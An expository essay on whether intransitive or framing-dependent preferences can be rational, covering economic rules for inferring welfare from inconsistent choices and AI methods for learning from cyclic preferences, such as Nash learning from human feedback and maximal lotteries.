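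Herb seems easier to criticize than this suggests. His only aim is a high return, and the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he could have bought. His preferences therefore conflict with his own aim, and we can say so without deciding which feelings are rational. This criticism would not apply to an investor who cared about the pairings for their own sake. Nor does it apply so easily to Maurice, who wants to avoid being a coward, because whether he is one may well depend on what he turned down.

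### What a choice of words reveals

Some framing effects can be defended in a similar way. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that responding differently to two logically equivalent descriptions is unreasonable only if the descriptions are also information equivalent, meaning that a listener can't learn anything relevant from the speaker's choice between them.

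*Framing effects and rationality* summarizes an experiment in which people rolled a die six times and described the result. The die had either five black sides and one white or five white and one black, and the experimenters had secretly weighted it. When each color came up three times, 83 percent of people described the result in terms of black if black was the rare color on the die, but only 36 percent did if it was the common one. People tended to mention whichever color had come up more often than they expected.

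Suppose a listener thinks black and white are equally likely to have been the rare color. If she hears "black three times out of six", she can put the probability that black was rare at 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or 70 percent. If she hears "white three times out of six", that probability is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or 21 percent. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but they justify very different conclusions.

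Listeners seem to pick up on such hints. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from one into the other and then hand over a "half-full" or "half-empty" glass. Those asked for a "half-empty" glass were more likely to hand over the one that had started full. In another experiment, people were more likely to mention a research team's success rate, rather than its failure rate, when the team was impressive than when it was terrible, even though both teams had the same rates. A patient who likes a treatment less when her doctor mentions its mortality rate may therefore be responding sensibly to a sign that the rate is unusually high.

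This justifies the direction of the effect but not necessarily its size. It also gives patients no reason to respond to the wording if they already know the usual mortality rate, or know that an experimenter picked the wording at random. The case is weaker for risky choices such as the Asian disease problem. The wording does reveal something about the speaker's preference, since 81 percent of people who preferred the sure option described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 percent of those who preferred the gamble. But Sher and McKenzie call these results preliminary, partly because participants usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the standard problem does not do.

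Levy (2022), in *Framing provides reasons*, also defends some framing effects, arguing that a frame can be a kind of implicit testimony. But a listener can correctly understand what a speaker implies and still be wrong to believe it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, had 597 people read a report that girls and boys do equally well at math. One version said that girls do just as well as boys, which makes boys the standard, and the other said that boys do just as well as girls. Participants then had to say which group was naturally more skilled.

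Among people who did not cite these sentences as an influence on their answer, 77 percent chose boys after reading the first version and 35 percent after reading the second. Among those who did cite them, the gap was smaller, at 51 percent versus 29 percent. People who were better at working out what such sentences imply were more likely to go along with the implication.

Holmes and colleagues see this as evidence that many framing effects arise naturally from communication and are not irrational. That seems only partly right here. The wording is some evidence of what the writer believes about boys and girls, but that belief is poor evidence about mathematical ability, especially in a report of equal test scores. A doctor's opinion of a treatment is usually better evidence of how well the treatment works.

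### Two descriptions of the same act

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further and argues that a framing effect can be rational even when a person knows that both descriptions refer to the same thing. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to the goddess Artemis before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez considers these preferences an appropriate response to a situation too complex for any single description to capture.

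Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences about outcomes with preferences about aspects of outcomes. This seems right. Most people have mixed feelings about hard decisions, and Agamemnon can welcome one aspect of the sacrifice and be horrified by another without ranking the sacrifice as a whole both above and below the alternative.

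*Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (Sher and McKenzie, 2022) offers a better defense of his conclusion. It points out that the rule against framing effects presupposes complete preferences, which rationality may not require. Suppose a woman can't rank two careers. She might accept the steadier job when a friend calls it secure and refuse it when the friend calls it predictable. Because she has no preference between the two, neither decision goes against a preference or is evidence of one.

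### Can a cycle be reasonable?

Maurice's cycle disappears once cowardice is part of the description. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a harder case in 1990, in which a man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. It works as follows:

- The device has settings from 0, which is off, to 1,000. The man can't feel the difference between any setting and the next.
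- Each week he can stay where he is or go up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never go back down.
- Every week he has an apparently good reason to go up, since he gets the money and feels no worse.
- At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would gladly give it all back to return to 0.

The self-torturer, as Quinn called him, prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. The car buyer's preferences had the same pattern, but he was ignoring small costs that he could easily have added up. Quinn thought the self-torturer's preferences could be reasonable. He advised choosing a sensible stopping point in advance and sticking to it, even though the man would prefer to go one step further when he got there.

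Defenders of transitivity reply that at least one step must make him worse off. If each setting has a single value to him, and the pain at 1,000 is worse than $10 million is good, then the thousand steps together do him more harm than good, so at least one must do more harm than its $10,000 does good. Someone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational would deny that each setting has a single value. But the man might also be able to detect small differences indirectly, which doesn't require that assumption. Settings 500 and 501 may feel the same when he compares them directly, but if 501 feels worse than 480 and 500 does not, then 500 and 501 must differ. This doesn't show that any one difference is bad enough to outweigh $10,000.

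The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin developed arguments that don't depend on imperceptible differences. In a simplified version, someone compares two years of torture with four years of slightly milder pain. The four years seem worse. Eight years of slightly milder pain than that seem even worse. After 30 such steps, the pain might be no worse than an occasional mosquito bite, but it would last about two billion years. If "worse than" is transitive, the mosquito bites are worse than the torture. Rachels and Temkin find this unbelievable and conclude that "worse than" is not transitive. If they are right, a person who always preferred the less bad option would have cyclic preferences for good reasons.

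One can instead accept that the bites are worse, on the grounds that nobody can really imagine two billion years of anything. Or one can reject a step, and hold that no amount of the milder pain is as bad as the more intense pain before it. It is hard to say which step to reject, since the two pains in each step are so similar.

In 2006, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore suggested why every step seems convincing. When two pains are about equally intense, people ignore the difference in intensity and judge by duration, but they can't ignore the difference between torture and a mosquito bite. This explanation is plausible because some people choose between gambles in the same way, following Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, but it doesn't show which of the judgments is wrong.

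Other philosophers think that transitivity is part of what preference means. Donald Davidson compared preference to length, which people couldn't measure with numbers if "longer than" were not transitive. In *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, Veit (2024) reports that the economist Paul Anand replied by comparing preference to sport, where a lower-ranked team may have just the right players to beat the champions. The comparison fits Maurice, who has a reason that applies to only one pair of options. It is less helpful when all the options are available at once, because for every option in a cycle there is another that the person prefers. Veit doubts that there is one true theory of rationality, and thinks that whether to assume transitivity should depend on the purpose of a model.

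### Testing a particular case

Even without a general theory, one can test whether a person has a good reason for answering differently in two contexts. The simplest test is to show her both versions of the question and ask whether she stands by her answers. The guest would, but a shopper who rated beef more highly when the label gave the percentage of lean meat instead of fat probably would not. However, experiments that asked people to reconsider their contradictions reached nearly opposite conclusions depending on the procedure, and some people may defend an answer just to avoid admitting a mistake.

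A second test is to give people the information that the context might carry and see whether their choices still depend on the context. One could tell the diner that the cook is good, or tell patients the usual mortality rate for similar treatments. If the menu or the wording then stops affecting their choices, it had probably changed their beliefs and not their preferences. If it still affects their choices, they may care about the context for its own sake, as the guest does, or they may have no good reason for choosing differently.

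It can also help to ask what someone would pay to choose in one context rather than another. Maurice might pay a travel agent not to offer him mountaineering, so that he could stay at home without feeling like a coward. Herb has no reason to pay for a list of shares without Volkswagen, since it wouldn't raise his return. A shopper who knows that two packages contain the same beef is unlikely to pay more for the one with the nicer label. But the answer can change over time. Before he starts, the self-torturer would pay for a device that locks at a moderate setting. Once it had locked, he would pay to have it unlocked.

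## Which choices should count when they conflict?

Sometimes a person has no good reason for choosing differently in two contexts, and a doctor, a cafeteria manager or the developer of a recommendation system still has to decide what is better for her. Economists have proposed several rules for doing this, which can give opposite answers from the same data. The following example is adapted from Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*. Helen buys snacks at work from a menu that lists whatever is available in alphabetical order. These are her last 100 choices:

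| On the menu | Mondays | Fridays |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, biscuit | Apple, 10 times | Apple, 15 times |
| Apple, cake | Cake, 10 times | Apple, 15 times |
| Biscuit, cake | Cake, 10 times | Cake, 15 times |
| Apple, biscuit, cake | Cake, 10 times | Apple, 15 times |

Helen clearly likes biscuits least. But on Mondays she takes cake over an apple, and on Fridays she does the opposite, although the food is the same.

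### Choices without exceptions

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2009) proposes the most cautious rule, which counts x as better than y, written x P* y, only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Helen never chooses biscuits when she could have apples or cake, so both count as better than biscuits for her. But she has chosen apples over cake and cake over apples, so neither counts as better than the other.

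This relation never forms a cycle, even when a person's choices do. Suppose x P* y, y P* z and z P* x, and she must choose one of exactly these three options. She can't choose y because x is available, z because y is available, or x because z is available. So at least one of the three statements must be false. The same argument works for longer cycles. The argument requires knowing what she would choose from every menu, because choices between pairs alone can still form a cycle.

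For example, the employer who preferred Ann to Ben, Ben to Cal and Cal to Ann may have to choose among all three. If he hires Ben, Ann no longer counts as better than Ben. Ben still counts as better than Cal, and Cal as better than Ann, but Ben and Ann are now unranked. The relation therefore has no cycle, but it isn't transitive.

Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other rule can rank more options without overruling some of the person's choices. If another rule ranks x above y and theirs does not, the person must have chosen y at least once when x was available, so the other rule implies that this choice was wrong.

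This caution leaves many options unranked. If someone chooses strawberry jam over any single alternative but buys nothing when a shop offers 30 flavors, the relation doesn't rank strawberry jam against buying nothing. Random mistakes can also remove rankings, and more data never adds any. If someone prefers apples to cake but takes the wrong one 5 percent of the time, the chance that 100 choices include no mistake is only about 0.6 percent.

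The rule also needs a way to separate the options from the circumstances of the choice, since redescribing the options can make any choices consistent. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A car's color stays the same whoever chooses the car, so color is part of the option. When Helen chooses is part of the circumstances, because it no longer applies if the manager chooses for her.

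### Leaving out misunderstandings

Bernheim and Rangel would ignore a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. She may have overlooked an option, forgotten a relevant fact or wrongly predicted the consequences. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left, which nobody would take as evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Evidence of a misunderstanding can come from the person's own account, a test of what she knew, or research on the brain. If someone chooses x after hearing the options described and y after reading part of the description in a dark room, the choice of x is the better guide to what she wants.

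Leaving out choices based on a misunderstanding can make it possible to rank options that conflicting choices left unranked. If Helen wrongly believes that Friday's cake is left over from the day before, her Friday choices don't show what she thinks of fresh cake. Only her Monday choices count, so cake ranks first. But if she is just in a different mood on Fridays, she hasn't misunderstood anything, and the conflict remains.

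One could also ask Helen on Sunday which day's choice to follow. Bernheim and Rangel object that her answer would be just one more choice, and one would need a reason to give it more authority than the others. They also reject following whatever she chooses most often, because the count depends on how one divides up the situations, and she may think most clearly in a rare one.

### Theories of how choices go wrong

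Rubinstein and Salant think we can learn more from Helen's choices if we start with a theory of why they vary. They assume that she has one true ranking and that something irrelevant to her welfare distorts it. The theory specifies which rankings her behavior could display for each true ranking she might have. We then keep only the true rankings that could have produced all of her choices.

One such theory is satisficing, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955. Suppose Helen reads down the menu and takes the first item that is good enough for her that day. If nothing is good enough, she takes the best item. On Mondays she passes over the apple at the top and takes the cake at the bottom. She must therefore like cake better than the apple, either because only the cake was good enough or because nothing was and the cake was the best item. On Fridays her standards may be lower, so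 she stops at the apple and never gets to the cake. The only true ranking that fits all her choices is cake, apple, biscuit.

This conclusion depends on the order of the menu. If the menu listed cake first and apples last, the same choices would imply that Helen prefers apples.

Choices can also rule out a theory. In another version of satisficing, a person who finds nothing good enough takes the last item she looked at. If Helen did this, she would take the biscuit on Mondays when the menu offers only an apple and a biscuit, but she takes the apple. Other theories fit her choices but don't settle whether she prefers apples or cake. One is that she only ever confuses items that are next to each other in her true ranking.

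The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti study people who first narrow down the options and then choose the best of the rest. If Helen considers only healthy snacks on Fridays, her choices then don't show that she likes apples more than cake, and her Monday choices are a better guide to what she likes. But if on Mondays she considers only filling snacks when there are any, and cake is the only filling one, her Friday choices are the better guide. Her choices alone can't show which is true.

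A theory of how people make mistakes can contradict even choices that never conflict. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who ranks four options as c, b, a, d on one occasion and as d, b, a, c on another. She puts b above a both times, and so does Bernheim and Rangel's relation. But suppose that whenever she mistakenly reverses two options, she also reverses everything between them. Only two true rankings could then have produced both answers: c, a, b, d and d, a, b, c. Both put a above b. This theory implies that she reported her whole ranking upside down on one of the two occasions, and overruling her on that basis would require strong independent evidence.

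### The fewest swaps

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the single ranking that comes closest to a person's choices. For each choice, they count how many available options a ranking P puts above the chosen one. These are the options that would have to swap places with the chosen one for the choice to fit. The best ranking is the one with the smallest total:

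swaps(P) = the sum, over all choices, of the number of available options that P ranks above the chosen one.

For Helen, the ranking apple, cake, biscuit requires 20 swaps, one for each Monday she chose cake over an apple. The ranking cake, apple, biscuit requires 30, and every other ranking requires more. The method therefore puts apples first, the opposite of what satisficing implies. Apples come first only because she bought more snacks on Fridays. If the numbers for the two days were reversed, cake would come first.

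Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their method finds the true ranking if the person chooses the better of any two options more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. Several standard models of random error meet this condition. Lu and Netzer extend the result to shoppers who divide a budget between goods, and find that only some models of interest meet the corresponding condition. The method can fail when people overlook good options. Someone who prefers cake to apples but notices the cake only 40 percent of the time will take the apple the other 60 percent, and the method will rank apples first.

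It can also contradict Bernheim and Rangel's relation. Suppose that, among applicants like Ann, Ben and Cal, the employer picks Ann over Ben 45 times, Ben over Cal 45 times, and Cal over Ann five times. He also chooses among all three five times and picks Ben each time. He never picks Ann when Cal is available, so Bernheim and Rangel's relation places Cal above Ann. But the ranking that requires the fewest swaps, ten, is Ann, Ben, Cal, which places Ann above Cal. That would be reasonable if the ten choices that conflict with this ranking were slips. Here it seems wrong, because the employer applied his rule carefully every time.

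### People who don't switch

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2020) start with people who choose the same option in every frame. Suppose 80 percent of Helen's colleagues choose cake over an apple on Mondays and 50 percent do on Fridays. If everyone who switches chooses cake on Mondays and an apple on Fridays, as Helen does, then 50 percent choose cake on both days, 20 percent choose an apple on both days, and 30 percent switch. Of the 70 percent who choose consistently, about 71 percent prefer cake.

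The preferences of the people who switch are harder to infer. Depending on how many of them prefer cake, between 50 and 80 percent of all the colleagues do. Those who switch may differ from the others, for example because people who prefer apples may be more easily swayed than people who prefer cake. Goldin and Reck therefore use data on automatic enrollment in pension plans to study how people's preferences are related to their sensitivity to the frame.

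This seems most useful for a decision that applies to everyone, such as choosing a default pension option. It is less informative about any one person. Helen may resemble her consistent colleagues, in which case she probably prefers cake, but her own choices provide no evidence of that.

### Choosing without mistakes

Many behavioral economists want to know what a person would choose if she made no errors of reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) calls this approach preference purification. In Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's version, the standard is what she would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

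Infante and colleagues describe a proposal for purifying preferences by calculation. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits a model to those answers, in which the patient may misjudge probabilities and give extra weight to losses. The doctor then sets both biases to zero and uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

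Infante and colleagues object that this approach assumes every person contains a rational agent, and that human psychology stops this agent from acting on its consistent preferences. In their example, Joe takes whichever of cake or fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the relevant information, including exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't settle which is better, SuperReasoner can follow the same inclination as Joe without making an error. Correcting Joe's reasoning would then leave his choices as inconsistent as before, and he would have no hidden preference to discover.

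Even when a difference between choices looks irrational, it can be unclear which choice is the mistake. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while others who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having just received a mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. The mistake is easier to identify when there is an independent standard. For example, Infante and colleagues accept that people who pay more than necessary for exactly the same energy supply are probably making a mistake.

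Defenders of purification have replied that it doesn't need an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's preferences fit together, not how she formed them. This avoids the odd psychology, but it doesn't obviously help with Helen, because ranking apples first is as coherent as ranking cake first. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, discusses the option of counting only choices that people make after rational deliberation. That could settle Helen's case if she thinks carefully on only one of the two days, but an observer would have to know how she made each choice.

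### Opportunity and well-being

Sugden's own alternative is to value a person's opportunities instead of asking which option is better for her. On his criterion, Helen is better off when she keeps all the options she had and gains another. A menu with both apples and cake is therefore better for her than a menu with only one of them, even if her preferences are inconsistent.

The criterion can't rank a menu of apples and biscuits against a menu of cake and biscuits, because neither includes everything on the other. It doesn't help a manager who has room for only one of them, or the doctor with the unconscious patient. It also works poorly for people who want fewer options, such as someone who takes a longer route to avoid a donut shop.

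One could also measure well-being directly, for example by asking Helen how she feels an hour after each snack. This would add information that her choices don't contain. But Infante and colleagues point out that people's reports of happiness also depend on context, because people give more weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time. Bernheim also sees serious conceptual difficulties in measuring well-being. Even an accurate measure of how Helen feels might leave out things she cares about, such as her health in ten years.

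### What a learning system would do

A system that recommends snacks to Helen has to deal with her conflicting choices somehow, even if its developers never thought about them. An ordinary reward model would give a similar answer to the swaps method. Apples win more of Helen's choices than cake does, so they get the higher score. The other approaches would require different data or a different kind of output:

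| Approach | Apple or cake? | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|
| Choices without exceptions | Neither | Learn a partial ranking and let Helen decide the rest |
| Satisficing | Cake | Record the order of the menu and model how she reads it |
| Fewest swaps | Apple | Record everything on the menu and find the closest ranking |
| People who don't switch | Probably cake | Vary the frame and learn from people whose choices stay the same |
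| Purification | Depends on the error | Estimate her biases, then predict her choices without them |
| Opportunity | Neither | Offer both without steering her |
| Measured well-being | Depends on her reports | Ask her later how she felt |

The swaps method seems best suited to random slips, and a theory of mistakes seems best suited to cases where independent evidence supports the theory. If neither applies, the system has little basis for choosing on Helen's behalf. Developers can't tell which case applies unless they record the circumstances of each choice, because a list of chosen and rejected options wouldn't show that Helen's choices depend on the day.

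### When the system changes the person

A recommendation system can also influence the choices it learns from. If it recommends cake every day, Helen may grow so fond of cake that she always chooses it. Her new choices would be consistent, and both Bernheim and Rangel's relation and the swaps method would rank cake first if applied only to those choices.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that AI developers should therefore pay attention to how preferences change. They treat preferences as something people form partly by interacting with technology, and divide them into layers, from momentary wants to goals, identity and values. In their model, a person's preferences and beliefs are part of the situation that the system affects, along with the outside world. The system tries to improve her well-being over time, within five constraints:

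- It should not create too much conflict between the layers of her preferences.
- She should be able to endorse what happened when she looks back at the end.
- It should not change her preferences too much or too quickly.
- It should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third constraint compares her expected preferences θₜ at each time t with the preferences θₜ′ she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention. If d measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the constraint requires

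d(θ₀, θ₀′) + d(θ₁, θ₁′) + … + d(θ_T, θ_T′) ≤ B,

where B is the total influence allowed up to the final time T. A second limit applies to the distance at each time.

These constraints would rule out some obvious manipulation, but they don't show which changes are good. A limit on the size of a change treats a new taste for apples the same as an equally large new taste for cake. Asking Helen afterward doesn't resolve this either, because once she has learned to love cake, she may be glad that she did. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that developers must also judge which changes count as improvements. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch without experiments, and it doesn't specify how to measure the layers or where to set the limits.

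Existing methods also favor some preferences over others, often implicitly. Kanwal and Tran cite Carroll and colleagues, who showed that learning from demonstrations favors the preferences people had early on. RLHF favors the judgments people make after interacting with the system, and recommendation systems tend to favor immediate engagement.

Carroll and colleagues also considered a cautious criterion similar to Bernheim and Rangel's. It permits a course of action only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes, and Kanwal and Tran expect that following the criterion would often mean doing nothing. That may be acceptable for a snack menu, but a tutoring system that never changed what its students wanted to learn would be a poor tutor. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education, a human tutor's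 influence may be a better baseline than no influence.

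## How can an algorithm learn from preferences that have no ranking?

Most of the rules for Helen's snacks look for a ranking behind her choices, or at least part of one. An algorithm can instead learn how often each option beats each of the others, and choose on that basis even if the results form a cycle. Suppose people compare three chatbot answers in pairs, with these results:

| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
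|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 40% | – | 70% | 55% |
| C | 80% | 30% | – | 55% |

If annotators compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model gives B and C the same score and puts A 0.41 lower. It predicts that A loses to B by 60 to 40, when A actually wins by that margin. The scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If annotators compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the model puts C first, just ahead of A, and B last, although nobody's preferences have changed.

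A developer could instead have the chatbot give answer A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. If an answer counts as winning half its contests with itself, the win rates against this mixture are:

A: 1/3 × 50% + 1/2 × 60% + 1/6 × 20% = 50%

B: 1/3 × 40% + 1/2 × 50% + 1/6 × 70% = 50%

C: 1/3 × 80% + 1/2 × 30% + 1/6 × 50% = 50%

No answer beats the mixture on average. With three answers in a cycle, each one's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B's win rate against C is 20 points above an even split, C's against A is 30 points above and A's against B is 10 points above, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 20:30:10. A appears twice as often as C, although the Bradley-Terry model ranked A last. C has a high average because of its wins over A, but it usually loses to B, the most common answer in the mixture.

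### Four kinds of winner

In research on dueling bandits, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best option in as few contests as possible. (The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slot machine.) When preferences can form cycles, researchers have to decide what "best" means. There are four common definitions:

- The Condorcet winner beats every other option more than half the time. The example has none.
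- The Copeland winner beats the largest number of other options. A, B and C each beat one, so they tie.
- The Borda winner has the highest average win rate. B and C tie.
- The von Neumann winner is a mixture that no option beats on average. Here it is the mixture of a third, a half and a sixth.

A von Neumann winner always exists. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the Copeland winner, and the von Neumann winner consists of that option alone. But a different option can be the Borda winner, and ordinary reward learning puts that option first because it ranks answers by their average win rate.

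### Finding the mixture by self-play

The von Neumann winner is also the Nash equilibrium of a simple game. Two players each name an answer, and the player whose answer people prefer wins. At the equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Munos, Valko and colleagues proposed training language models to play this game. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into learning a preference model and then finding the equilibrium.

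The preference model is a network that estimates the probability that people will prefer one answer to another. Like a reward model, it is trained to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, but it doesn't have to score each answer. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the network took a text and two summaries as input and predicted which summary people would prefer. At its best, it was right about 78 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a reward model of the same size. This small gain may not come from cycles, because seeing both summaries at once may make them easier to compare.

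In the second step, a language model π plays against an opponent π′. As *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which applies the method to image generators, writes the objective, π tries to maximize the following quantity and π′ tries to minimize it:

P(π beats π′) − τ KL(π, start) + τ KL(π′, start).

KL measures how far each player has moved from the starting model, and τ sets how large the penalty is for moving. The penalty can change the result noticeably. If the starting model gives A, B and C equally often and τ is 0.1, the equilibrium is about 24 percent A, 48 percent B and 28 percent C, and C now appears more often than A.

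Because the game is the same for both players, one model can play both sides. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models in this way, rewarding each answer according to how often it beat the model's other answers. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, give a simple version of the update:

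new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(η × win rate of y against the current model),

where η sets the size of the step. Starting from equal shares, A wins 43 percent of the time, and B and C win 53 percent each. With η at 1, the first update lowers A to 31 percent and raises B and C to 34 percent each. This agrees with the Bradley-Terry scores. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves that when preferences are nearly transitive, the first round of self-play is always close to training on a single score, and that the cyclic part has an effect only from the second round.

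In the second round, B wins slightly more often than C because C is now more common than A. As B spreads, A starts to recover. Without a penalty, the shares keep cycling, but their average over many rounds approaches a third, a half and a sixth. Huang and colleagues' convergence theorem covers only this average, but in their experiments they trained for three rounds and tested the model from each round, so the theorem offers little assurance about those models.

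### Vectors instead of scores

A network that reads two answers at a time has to run once for every pair, and its verdict can depend on which answer it reads first. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. It reads each answer separately and gives it a vector, which in the simplest version has two numbers, x and y. The log-odds that answer i beats answer j are then

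s(i,j) = xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the result, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two win probabilities add up to 1. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (−0.47, 0.41) for B and (−0.47, −1.39) for C reproduce the example. For C against A the formula gives 1.39, or odds of 4 to 1, so C has an 80 percent chance of winning. If every answer has the same y, the formula reduces to a difference between two scores, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Vectors with enough entries can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

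Zhang and colleagues tested their general preference model on artificial cycles. They also compared it with a Bradley-Terry model for training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two sizes of preference model and two training methods. After three rounds, training with the general preference model led to a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all four comparisons, but a lower one in all four when the evaluation corrected for answer length. In one comparison, it produced answers 65 percent longer than Bradley-Terry training did. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the general preference model may give longer answers higher scores because they are more comprehensive. It may also have learned to favor length itself.

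### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Huang and colleagues point out that two numbers per answer are too few to represent a cycle together with an answer that beats all of its members. The vectors in a cycle have to point in directions all around the origin, but any one vector beats only those on one side of it. Longer vectors can solve this in some cases but not in all. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score r:

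s(i,j) = rᵢ − rⱼ + cyclic part.

In the example, the log-odds of 60, 70 and 80 percent are 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39. The transitive part gives A a score of −0.33, B 0.15 and C 0.18. The cyclic part adds 0.88 to the log-odds of each of A over B, B over C and C over A. These preferences are therefore mostly cyclic, and the remaining ranking barely separates B from C.

Huang and colleagues tested the hybrid on artificial cycles too, constructed like Zhang and colleagues', with a fourth answer that beat the other three. It identified the best answer sooner than the general preference model and ended up more accurate. They also trained all three kinds of model on 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2. These are the average scores for the best version of each:

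| Preference model | Based on Gemma 2B | Based on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| General preference model | 56.40 | 70.08 |
| Hybrid | 57.63 | 70.95 |

The hybrid's lead is small, and cycles probably don't explain it, because the test mostly involves picking the correct answer out of four, and a good score is enough for that. Design details mattered about as much. Letting the vectors vary in length raised one version of the larger hybrid from 70.67 to 71.25. Huang and colleagues emphasize the hybrid's advantage on questions with several equally good answers, which for the larger model was apparently one question out of 102.

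Training a language model with the hybrid produced larger gains. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the model trained with the smaller hybrid won 46.8 percent of comparisons, against 42.1 percent with the general preference model and 40.9 percent with Bradley-Terry. But the training schedule gave most of the weight to the transitive part, which is the ordinary score. In the first of the three rounds, the transitive part had a weight of 2 and the cyclic part had a weight of 0. By the third, the weights were still 1.58 and 0.42. With the larger hybrid, this schedule produced a length-corrected win rate of 41.9 percent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 40.6 percent for equal weights and 38.7 percent for starting with the cyclic part. These results don't suggest that the cyclic part caused most of the improvement.

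### Alignment as a maximal lottery

Voting theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery when the contests are majority votes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* proves that Nash learning without a KL penalty targets this lottery, and argues that developers should prefer it to RLHF for that reason. Adding near-copies of one answer doesn't change the other answers' shares. Indifferent people don't distort the result, provided they choose at random. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only random voting rule that satisfies suitable versions of Arrow's conditions.

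To test the idea, the researchers trained small language models to name a favorite color, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. When three equal-sized groups had rankings that formed a Condorcet cycle, a model trained by self-play named each color about a third of the time. A model trained with RLHF always named green, which was no more popular than red or blue. In the second test, the RLHF model's choice switched from blue to red when green was added as a third option. The self-play model chose blue, the Condorcet winner, with or without green.

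Liu and colleagues, who proved that majority cycles become almost certain as answers are added, also proved that, without ties or a KL penalty, Nash learning produces a mixture exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle among some of the answers doesn't guarantee a mixture. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle but a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 percent of the vote, so the trained model always gives the fourth. Without a Condorcet winner, the mixture includes only answers from the smallest group whose members all beat every answer outside it, and it may leave out some of that group.

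Under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues' theorem on cycles, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the number of answers grows. With a panel of three annotators, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers, so quadrupling the answers roughly halves it. The researchers conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences, but the variety it preserves, like the cycles in their theorem, comes from the small size of the panel.

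### Majorities, minorities and chance

A mixture doesn't necessarily give each group its favorite in proportion to the group's size, either. Suppose 45 percent of users rank the three mortgage answers, from best to worst, as short, detailed, cautious, while 35 percent rank them detailed, cautious, short, and 20 percent cautious, short, detailed. The maximal lottery gives the short answer 60 percent of the time, the cautious one 30 percent, and the detailed one only 10 percent, although it is the favorite of 35 percent of users. Overall, users get their first choice 36.5 percent of the time and their last choice equally often. Always giving the short answer would do better on both counts, with 45 percent first choices and 35 percent last choices. Asking users which kind of answer they want would do better still.

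With only two answers to choose from, the one that 51 percent of people prefer always wins. How strongly people feel makes no difference, so a joke that 60 percent find slightly funnier wins even if it offends the other 40 percent and the alternative doesn't. In the second test with colors, red was everyone's first or second choice, while blue was the last choice of two fifths of the people. If they strongly disliked blue, red would have been a sensible compromise. RLHF did choose red, but it couldn't have taken that dislike into account, because pairwise choices don't record how strongly people feel.

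Random answers are harmless when someone asks for a joke, but less so when two people with the same mortgage get different advice. Because the preferences form a cycle, a majority will also prefer some other answer to whichever one the model gives. In the example with A, B and C, a developer who wants one consistent answer could choose B, because it loses by the smallest majority.

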